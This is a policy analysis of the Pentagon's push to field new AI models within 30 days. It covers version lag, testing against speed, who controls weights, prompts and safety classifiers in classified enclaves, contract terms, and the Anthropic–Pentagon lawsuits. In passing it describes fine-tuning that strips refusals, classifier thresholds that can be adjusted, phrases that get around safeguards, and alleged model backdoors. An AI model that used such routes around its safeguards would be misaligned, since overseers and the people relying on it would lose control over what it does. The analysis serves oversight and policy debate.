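Hegseth's order does not define "deployed", so an office might claim success when a model is available in one classified cloud, even if Maven's users are still on its predecessor. The order also sets no separate deadlines for Secret and Top Secret networks. Strictly, it requires only a schedule that makes deployment within 30 days possible, so an agency could have one and still decide to wait.

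Lag is also measured from public release, which some models never have. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, which was not yet publicly available. If so, the agency's lag was negative, though the reports don't establish that the model ran on an air-gapped network. A variant like Claude Gov, by contrast, may need weeks of extra training after the ordinary model's public release. Measuring from that release can make a company that adapts its models for classified work look slower than one that delivers them unchanged.

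Companies have a reason to take the order seriously even if nobody enforces the 30-day deadline. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* advised contractors that the Pentagon may start choosing suppliers partly by how often they update. A developer can promise to deliver a package quickly, but the cloud provider and the government control much of what follows. The criterion therefore works best for judging the developer's part of the process. It can't fairly measure the whole 30 days unless the government also commits to a timetable for testing and approval.

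In the same memo, Hegseth gave the office 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which are to be another primary criterion for buying models. If evaluators apply them to each new version, they will have one more set of tests to finish within the month.

### Evidence of compliance

**Unclassified networks.** OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, published on 9 February 2026, announced a custom ChatGPT for the platform, which arrived 203 days later. This was only a first delivery, but it shows that the order did not produce a fast result on the department's most prominent AI platform.

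**Secret networks.** The offer of GPT-5.2 is the closest thing to evidence of a company meeting the 30-day target. The thirtieth day after the model's public release was 10 January 2026, but without the exact date of Microsoft's January announcement, it is impossible to tell whether the company met the target. Either way, Hegseth's order is very unlikely to have been the cause, because he signed it on 9 January and Microsoft must have been preparing the model before then.

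In September, Emil Michael told reporters that Maven's users had "newer versions" of ChatGPT, according to Vincent. Michael did not name the versions, which could have been a few weeks or most of a year old and still newer than what those users had before.

**Top Secret networks.** Microsoft's offer also covered its Top Secret cloud, but there is little other evidence about these networks. The department's own platform, GenAI.mil, had not reached classified networks by the summer. In *Cameron Stanley*, Edwards (2026) quoted Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as "looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels". The same article includes a statement that the platform already ran at Impact Levels 6 and 7, but Stanley's own words are better evidence, and that statement probably confuses GenAI.mil with the May agreements.

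Stanley runs the office that Hegseth ordered to meet the 30-day target. In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May, four months after the order, he reported that Maven had more than 50,000 users, that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million, and that his office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He did not mention the target or give the age of any model. A public hearing on the strategy would have been a natural place to report success, but the omission doesn't prove the office had missed the target, since he might have preferred to discuss model versions in a closed session.

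Hegseth had also told the office to measure how quickly its main AI projects deployed new capabilities and to report the results monthly to the deputy secretary. These reports could settle the question, but they are not public. In November 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, 2026), and Stanley said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

Officials' accounts suggest that approval within 30 days is still unusual. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy lieutenant, found that authorizations in the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer, and concluded that existing processes cannot meet the target. In the summer Stanley said that an authorization could take up to two years, long enough for a model to be outdated before anyone used it.

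Those figures describe whole systems, and a new set of weights inside an authorized service may need much less. Courtney saw GenAI.mil as a way to authorize the platform once instead of authorizing every model separately. At the end of 2026, a model can probably be made available in an established cloud within 30 days, but agencies probably do not regularly achieve that for the applications people use. One good example supports the first claim. The second is an inference from slow approvals and the lack of any published success.

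### What a lag costs in capability

One way to express a release lag as a difference in capability is to compare models' time horizons, a measure from the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. METR's 2025 estimates were about nine minutes for GPT-4o and 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1. When GPT-4o received its Top Secret authorization in January 2025, the public had been using o1 for six weeks. Cleared users were waiting for a model with less than a quarter of the time horizon of the newest public one.

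The gap was smaller at Los Alamos. METR estimated that o3, the laboratory's model, could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, compared with two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. In late August 2025, the laboratory's model could therefore manage tasks about two thirds as long as the public model could. The laboratory's lag in days was about half that of GPT-4o, but much of the difference between the two capability gaps came from what OpenAI happened to release in each period.

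If the time horizon doubles every H months, a lag of L months leaves the public model ahead by a factor of about 2^(L/H). METR first estimated H at about seven months, based on models from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months.

| Lag | Public model's lead if H = 7 | Public model's lead if H = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
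| 7 months | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 5 times |

At the faster pace, the average user in the earlier example has a model that can handle software tasks about a third as long as those the public model can handle. Just before a replacement, it can handle tasks only a fifth as long. A one-month lag makes very little difference by comparison.

These ratios probably exaggerate the loss for many classified tasks. If the older model already finds 19 of the 20 contradictions in the analyst's forty field reports, a newer one can find only one more, however much better it is at writing software. The loss is larger for agents that work through dozens of steps, because small improvements at each step compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps without an error 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so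 61% of the time.

There is almost no direct evidence from classified users. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. He was defending a change of supplier during a lawsuit, and he did not say which Claude version they had been using. If it was an old one, their preference may reflect version lag more than differences between the companies.

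### Speed against testing

Hegseth's argument for parity is that military AI is a race and the side that learns and updates faster will win. The capability figures partly support this. Other countries' forces can also get public models on the day of release, either directly or through front companies. An American analyst with a ten-month-old model could therefore have a worse tool than an opponent with an ordinary subscription.

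In September, Michael criticized the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model. He said that if it had fallen behind its competitors, troops would have been left with a worse model. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that staff should have the same capabilities at work that civilians have in everyday life. She also wanted training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

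Keeping an old version also has risks. Its known faults remain unfixed, and people have had longer to find ways to trick the public version.

The case for waiting depends on what the extra time would reveal. Suppose a new model makes a serious error on one prompt in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing that error at least once, evaluators need about 3,000 test prompts:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, judging them all takes 500 hours. Four experts could finish in a little over three weeks, just within a month. If the error happens once in 100,000 prompts, the same confidence takes about 300,000 prompts and 50,000 hours, or about six years for the four experts. A 30-day deadline can therefore be long enough to find fairly common faults, if the Pentagon has enough evaluators. Waiting three or even six months would make little difference for very rare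 faults.

The time matters most for problems that testers can't find by running more prompts. Analysts learn where a model tends to go wrong and check those parts of its answers more carefully. A new version may make different mistakes, which take a few weeks of real work to notice. With a new version every three months, analysts would have to relearn this each time.

The Pentagon's testing system is also not ready for this pace. Courtney found that each service sets its own standard of evidence, so a model that meets the Air Force's standard may have to be tested again for the Navy. The department's manual for testing AI does not require testers to attack a model as an enemy would. Courtney warned that the Pentagon could field systems that are "operationally competent yet adversarially fragile". Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing models, but it isn't due until June 2027.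 Until then, a faster schedule mostly means either less testing or repeated testing under pressure.

Hegseth's memo contains no estimates to support its claim that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning a model that does not fully behave as its developers and users intend. Which risk is greater surely differs between uses. Waiting usually means using the old model for another month or two and losing the extra work the new one would have done. That is worthwhile if further testing has a reasonable chance of finding a fault that would do more harm than the delay.

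For drafting, summarizing and searching, Hegseth is probably right. The analyst can check the new model's contradictions against the field reports and go back to the old version if it does badly. His claim is much harder to defend for targeting. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks, and had cut targeting from days to seconds. He did not say how much of this relied on frontier language models. But at that speed, people have little time to notice that a new version makes a different kind of mistake before it leads to a strike, which can't be undone.

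Courtney proposed matching the tests to how a model is used. Chatbots and summarizing tools would get 72 hours of automated checks. Intelligence aids that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by the next. Weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process, with no fixed deadline. This is more sensible than one limit for every use, but the 15-day review helps only after one service has certified the tool, and Courtney set no time limit for that first certification.

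An enclave with enough chips could also run two versions at once. Analysts could try the new model on work they can check while targeting applications stayed on the version already tested. The Pentagon could then truthfully report that it had deployed the latest model within 30 days, even though its most consequential systems were several releases behind.

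## Who can change a model after delivery

Someone must be able to block a model change as well as make one if targeting applications are to stay on a tested version while analysts try a newer one. Who can do each depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows.

A party has technical control over a change if it can make or block the change itself, for example because it holds the administrator's account or the only copy of the new weights. It has contractual control if another party has promised to act, or not to act, in a certain way. On a commercial service, the developer usually has both. If a customer breaks the usage policy, the developer can find out from its own records and close the account. In an enclave, the developer may have only contractual control.

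Anthropic was in that position with Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The companies whose platforms the Pentagon used had made a binding agreement to follow this policy, but Anthropic could learn of a breach only from someone with access.

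Any information a developer does get is likely to be second-hand. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when speaking to a software vendor that supported the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

If Anthropic discovered a breach, it could sue, end the contract or decline to supply the next model, but none of these steps would switch off the copy already running in the enclave. Its most direct legal claim would probably be against the partner that accepted the policy, not the Pentagon.

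### Claude Gov in an isolated cloud region

In the tables below, starting a change means preparing and initiating it. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how such systems normally work, because no public document describes the particular deployment.

| Change to | Who can start it | Who approves it | Who can delay or refuse it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic, by offering a new model; the Pentagon can ask for one | The Pentagon and the cloud provider | Either approver; Anthropic, by not supplying a model | Court record |
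| System prompt | Integrator, perhaps with the agency | User agency | User agency or integrator | Inferred |
| Safety classifiers | Anthropic, by supplying a new monitor | The Pentagon and the cloud provider | Either approver; Anthropic, by not supplying one | Inferred |
| Serving software | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, within the terms of its authorization | Authorizing official | General cloud rules |
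| User access | User agency or integrator | User agency | User agency, integrator or cloud provider | General cloud rules |

If any one of Anthropic, the Pentagon or the cloud provider does nothing, the old version stays in use. A sudden change is therefore very unlikely, but one slow party can hold up an improvement that the other two want.

The system prompt is different because the integrator can probably edit it without asking Anthropic. The integrator could tell Claude to answer more briefly, or to assume that every user has authority to see targeting data. A user agency that wants predictable behaviour therefore needs to control changes to the prompt as carefully as changes to the model.

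### OpenAI's classified cloud agreement

The agreement OpenAI signed in February 2026 gives the developer a larger continuing role, by the company's own account. OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It expected to verify compliance with its usage limits itself.

OpenAI's statement does not explain what "in the loop" means. Researchers might review prompts flagged by a classifier, or they might only advise when asked. The statement also leaves out who approves new weights, how an updated classifier gets across the security boundary, and whether the company must warn the Pentagon before changing a classifier.

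| Change to | Who can start it | Who approves it | Who can delay or refuse it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI, by offering a new model | Probably the Pentagon and the cloud provider | Probably either approver; OpenAI, by not supplying a model | Inferred |
| System prompt | OpenAI or whoever builds the application | Unknown | Unknown | None public |
| Safety classifiers | OpenAI | OpenAI for the content; probably the Pentagon for entry to the network | OpenAI; probably the Pentagon | OpenAI's statement for its own role; the rest inferred |
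| Serving software | Cloud provider or OpenAI | Probably the cloud provider, within its authorization | Authorizing official | Inferred |
| User access | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, within the contract's limits | The Pentagon; OpenAI can end the contract after a breach | OpenAI's statement for the limits and termination; the rest inferred |

A company can have discretion over what a classifier does without having the power to install it. If OpenAI retrains a classifier at its own offices, the new file still has to enter the classified network, and the Pentagon can probably hold it at the boundary. Engineers inside the network could avoid the transfer by adjusting the classifier there, perhaps by changing the score at which it blocks a request, but they would still be working on a system that a government official had authorized.

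The contract also restricts who may use the service. In an update on 2 March, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use it. Serving them would require a new agreement. OpenAI did not describe any technical means of enforcing this restriction.

The excerpts that OpenAI published don't resolve a more serious conflict between two terms. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols, while OpenAI keeps full discretion over the safeguards. If a classifier blocked a planner's lawful request, the Pentagon could argue that it had paid for every lawful use, and OpenAI could reply that it had never given up the right to block.

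OpenAI also said that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so that a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. The excerpts support this only in part. They date the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (25 January 2023), but the limit on directing such weapons applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a phrase with no date. A future administration could argue that it means whatever policy is then in force.

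Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. He later apologized for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and wrote that it did not reflect his considered views. A competitor's angry message is weak evidence either way. Better evidence would be a case in which an OpenAI classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon wanted answered, but no such case is public.

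Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which credited The Information with the first report. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* added that Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Google's engineers may still be the only people who can alter the filters, in which case the company would keep technical control while the government had the contractual right to require changes. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has both technical control of its safeguards and the contractual right to decide how they change.

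### Models on government hardware

When an agency owns the computers, the developer has less control over the model after delivery. One example is the o3 deployment on Venado at Los Alamos, which OpenAI planned with Microsoft. The parties have not published terms on who may change the system, so most of what follows is inferred from the laboratory's physical control of the machine.

The other example is Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which runs on a customer's premises. On its small appliance, the customer's own administrator installs the packages that Google signs.

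| Change to | Who can start it | Who approves it | Who can delay or refuse it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, by supplying a file; the agency, by asking for or installing one | Agency | Agency; the developer, by not supplying a file | One delivery documented at Los Alamos; the rest inferred |
| System prompt | Agency or its contractor | Agency | Agency | Inferred |
| Safety classifiers | Agency, for any that run on site; developer, by supplying new ones | Agency | Agency | Inferred |
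| Serving software | Google for its appliance; the laboratory and its suppliers for Venado | Agency | Agency | Google's instructions; inferred for Venado |
| User access | Agency | Agency | Agency | Inferred |

The agency can refuse an update by not installing it. Making its own changes is harder. If the appliance accepts only packages that Google has signed, the agency can't install an altered version of Google's software.

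An agency that can read the weights and has enough chips could also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Los Alamos, for example, might fine-tune o3 to handle its own physics codes better. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, often with far less computing than the original training took, so a developer that hands over readable weights has only a licence term to protect the safeguards inside them. The developer could keep some technical control by encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved equipment. Whether OpenAI did this at Los Alamos is not public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agency can fine-tune one freely unless the licence forbids it.

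### What contracts and procurement rules require

The Pentagon's general position is that suppliers should not restrict lawful use. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Holland & Knight warned contractors that this would conflict with common commercial safeguards and usage policies, and that they might need separate products for military customers. The department had not released the standard wording when LexBlog described the plan. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, but the agreements it has signed since January use similar phrases. The eight companies in the May 2026 agreements accepted deployment "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

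"Any lawful use" governs what the customer may do with a model, but doesn't by itself oblige the developer to change a model that refuses a lawful request. Claude could refuse such a request because of its training, even if Anthropic had dropped every restriction from its usage policy. To overcome the refusal, the Pentagon would need a right to demand a different version, permission to fine-tune the existing one, or a promise like Google's to adjust the filters. Google's promise reportedly covers "safety settings and filters", which may not include retraining the weights. OpenAI has said it won't supply models without safety training. No public agreement for a classified deployment gives the government an express right to fine-tune.

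The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, issued an AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse. The government may run its own automated tests of the model, and may suspend the model's use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem.

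The notice term is weaker than it may look because, as Will describes it, the contractor has seven days to report a change but does not need permission to make it. The contractor may not have to report a change it considers an improvement. Suppose a new classifier blocks more attempts to extract weapons information but also blocks some legitimate questions from a defence chemist. The contractor could consider this a stronger safeguard while the chemist considers it worse performance, and they could disagree about whether the change had to be reported.

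In most enclaves, the air gap already prevents unannounced changes to the weights. A contractual ban on unannounced changes matters most where the developer can still alter part of the system after delivery, as OpenAI says it can with its classifiers. Without a ban, an analyst could find that the system refuses a question it answered the day before.

GSA's clause probably has little reach over the Pentagon's classified work, because it applies to GSA's own contracts and the Pentagon signed its 2025 prototype deals and 2026 agreements itself. It could matter when an agency buys a model through GSA, which arranged in August 2025 to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a developer could not use its standard terms to avoid the notice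 requirement. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an official exception to its existing regulations, and a formal rulemaking is to follow. An earlier draft also covered change management, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October to carry out President Trump's 2025 order that the government buy only AI that is truthful and politically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that compliance is mandatory, though each part of the department may adapt the wording. According to an attachment, contractors further from the developer will usually have less information about the model. In a system like Palantir's, the company that signs the contract may therefore be unable to explain why a new version answers differently. Trump's order allows exceptions for national security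 systems, so the templates may not apply to every classified deployment.

Congress has so far legislated more on assessment than on control. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which is in force, requires a common framework for assessing models by June 2027. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI.

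A separate Senate bill, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would cover a case that GSA's notice term misses, in which a developer learns something new about a model that hasn't changed. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it material. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and would have to certify at least every 90 days that their earlier disclosures were still accurate. Vincent's account of the bill mentions no power for either side to force or block an update.

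| Instrument | Main term on use or changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's AI strategy, January 2026 | "Any lawful use" in all AI contracts | In force as an internal order; standard clause not public |
| OpenAI agreement, February 2026 | All lawful purposes; OpenAI controls its safeguards | Signed; published in part by OpenAI |
| Google agreement, April 2026 | Google adjusts filters at the government's request | Signed; wording known from press reports |
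| Eight-company agreements, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | Announced; full terms not public |
| GSA's AI clause | Seven-day notice of harmful changes; right to suspend use | In force since 19 October 2026 for GSA contracts |
| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | Proof that models are truthful and neutral | In force; wording adaptable |
| Authorization act for 2026 | Common framework for assessing models | In force; framework due June 2027 |
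| Authorization act for 2027 | Not final | Not law as of October 2026 |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Seven-day and 72-hour reports | Proposed in October 2026 |

No terms made public so far require a developer to get the government's approval before changing a safeguard. The Pentagon may have that right of approval under a secret contract, and it has some of that power in practice because it controls what enters its networks.

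### The case for government control

Military staff need a tool to behave in an operation as it did in rehearsal. Suppose planners spend two weeks testing their prompts on one version, and the developer tightens a classifier the night before the operation. Some requests that worked in rehearsal now fail, and nobody knows why. The developer may have had a good reason for the change, but it did not know about the operation and so could not schedule the change around it.

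Defence officials also object to a private company having a say in military decisions. At a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Michael later declared that, in a December negotiation, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, officers might have had to wait for a company's permission while under attack, which a military would probably not accept. Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted such a role. In his March statement, he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

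The best reply is that predictability requires the power to hold back changes, not the power to remove limits. A restriction that both sides agree to in a contract before delivery is predictable. The Pentagon can plan around it or buy from someone else, and a company that declines one kind of work has no veto over the military if seven others will do it. When the department signed with Google, its AI chief, Stanley, called avoiding dependence on a single vendor a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. But the reply is weaker when one model is much better than the others, or when replacing it takes months.

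"Lawful" may also be too low a standard. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a picture of almost anyone's life, which legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the rules. The government answers that Congress should fix a bad law and that a supplier's usage policy is a poor substitute. That is right in principle, but Congress can take years to act, and the model is already available.

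### The case for developer control

Developers know things about their models that a customer doesn't. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including where they fail. He argued publicly that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. A developer can also monitor its commercial service, where far more people use the model than in any enclave. If a user there finds a phrase that gets around the safeguards, the company can retrain a classifier while the agency still doesn't know about the phrase.

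However, a company can share what it knows without controlling the system. It could give the Pentagon a list of known failures and let officials decide what to do. The Pentagon also knows things the developer does not, because it can test a model on prompts that imitate its real work. A developer that has never seen a targeting cell at work may misjudge which faults matter there.

Anthropic's two limits also rested on more than technical knowledge. Its objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, which tests could confirm or disprove. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly technical, because Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but it was mostly about what a government should be allowed to do. Expertise in training models gives a company no special authority on that question. Like any business, it has the right to decline work it thinks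 is wrong. But the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal led to litigation in two courts, and the federal appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon's removal of the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

Sharing information may not be enough if the customer can ignore it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection to Google's agreement in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He wrote that the company "can't veto usage", had promised to modify its filters on request, and had received only "aspirational language" in return. An official who wants a filter removed before an operation has a strong reason to discount a warning from the company that built it.

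The government has the better case for controlling when changes happen, because only the agency using the model knows what a change might interrupt. The agency should be able to delay any change, including a new classifier, until an operation is over. On removing safeguards, the developer's case is stronger, at least where the safeguard addresses a known fault in the model. A contract could require the agency's consent before a change takes effect, and the developer's written assessment before anyone removes a safeguard. The agency could still overrule the assessment, but an official would have to sign that decision.

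## The court dispute over developer control

Anthropic and the Pentagon never agreed on who should have the final say over what Claude will do, and in March 2026 the company sued. Most of the public evidence on what a developer can do to a model inside an enclave comes from its two lawsuits. They also led to rulings that seem to contradict each other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco rejected the Pentagon's reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk, and in September an appeals court in Washington accepted them.

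### From a contract term to a security risk

The disagreement began in autumn 2025 during talks about deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, an unclassified system, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. The department wanted a contract that let it, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted a different supplier.

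At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting. In an account the government did not dispute, she said Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and had not said the model was insecure.

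Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour after Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, though government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal power to do so. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Continuing to use the model after calling its maker a threat makes more sense if the maker cannot reach the copy already installed.

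Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of US law that covers the armed forces, dates from 2010 and allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives him a similar power with a wider definition of risk. Challenges to decisions under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

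### The Michael memorandum and Anthropic's evidence

The government's technical reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth's announcement. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, said his office had taken over such assessments for AI.

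Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. He argued that because nobody can fully inspect how an AI model works, the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways into a system).

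Much of this would be true of a commercial service, but to do it in an enclave Anthropic would need access, and Michael did not say how it would get that access. The district court found no description of such a route in the government's file, even in general terms.

Anthropic replied with written declarations from its chief science officer and from Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Ramasamy answered Michael's technical claims almost point by point.

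| Michael's claim | Ramasamy's evidence | The government's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access or shut down a deployed model | Gave up the claim |
| Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation | Deployed models are static, and an update means training a whole new model to replace the old one | Argued that Anthropic might alter a future version |
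| Claude could drift | A deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own | Did not pursue the claim |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it | Kept the claim, but for future versions |

Ramasamy works for Anthropic and had an interest in the outcome. But the government and its contractors run the classified networks, so the government was better placed than he was to know whether Anthropic had a connection into them. If one had existed, government engineers could have described it to the judge, under seal if necessary. The government offered no such evidence, which makes his account of access about as reliable as a supplier's statement can be.

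His point about drift needs qualifying, because a static model can still become less useful as the world changes. If a navy launches a new class of ship after Claude's training ends, the analyst's copy will have no information about it except what is in the documents she gives it. This is a real drawback of version lag, but Anthropic doesn't cause it by adding data, contrary to what Michael suggested. The usual fix is a newer model.

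His evidence also covers only what Anthropic can do directly. The integrator, Palantir, and the cloud provider can turn off a system they operate, and Palantir had promised to follow Anthropic's usage policy. In principle, Anthropic could have accused Palantir of breaking that promise and pressed it to stop. Something like this seems to have worried Michael. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), journalists had reported that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the use. Pressure through a contractor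 would also be slower and more visible than a remote switch, and the Pentagon could tell the contractor to carry on.

The government's case changed as the evidence came in. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that the department worried Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", and that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

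Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, counted these changes against the government as a sign that it had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. The changes also strengthened the government's argument, because Anthropic fully controls how it trains the replacement model, even though it has no control over the weights already inside the enclave.

### The California ruling

Lin had blocked the government's measures in March with a preliminary injunction. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Much of her order concerns free speech and fair procedure. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

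Lin's reading of Section 3252 matters more for update control. Congress wrote the law to deal with an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. Lin took this to mean covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not agree to and had argued about it for months. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

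Lin treated the government's silence on the installed version of Claude as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded". The Pentagon had told its staff to audit existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found anything.

The judge also reasoned that concern about future Claude models was not an emergency and could not excuse skipping a hearing, because the Pentagon did not dispute that it controls when a new model goes into use. The government had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a weakness introduced by Anthropic. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so distrust of Anthropic was the only reason left for singling out the company.

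Lin doubted that the distrust was genuine. On 2 March, Michael called the risk "unacceptable". Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government never explained what had changed. It later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in several sensitive areas, though a government can distrust a company and still want its best product, especially for defensive work on software flaws.

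The ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin repeated that the department could choose any AI supplier, and the government had never disputed that Anthropic was willing to help it stop using Claude. She also noted that Hegseth had declared milder measures unavailable with no sign that he had considered any. One obvious option would have been to refuse new Claude versions, which the Pentagon already had the power to do.

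### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit viewed the risk differently and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war. Two weeks later, Anthropic repeated its technical case, telling the court that it could not control how the military used a deployed model, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

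On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The majority read the 2018 act as applying whenever "any person" could "manipulate" how a product is designed or operates and thereby "deny" its function, as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. On that reading, the person doesn't have to be an adversary or have a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

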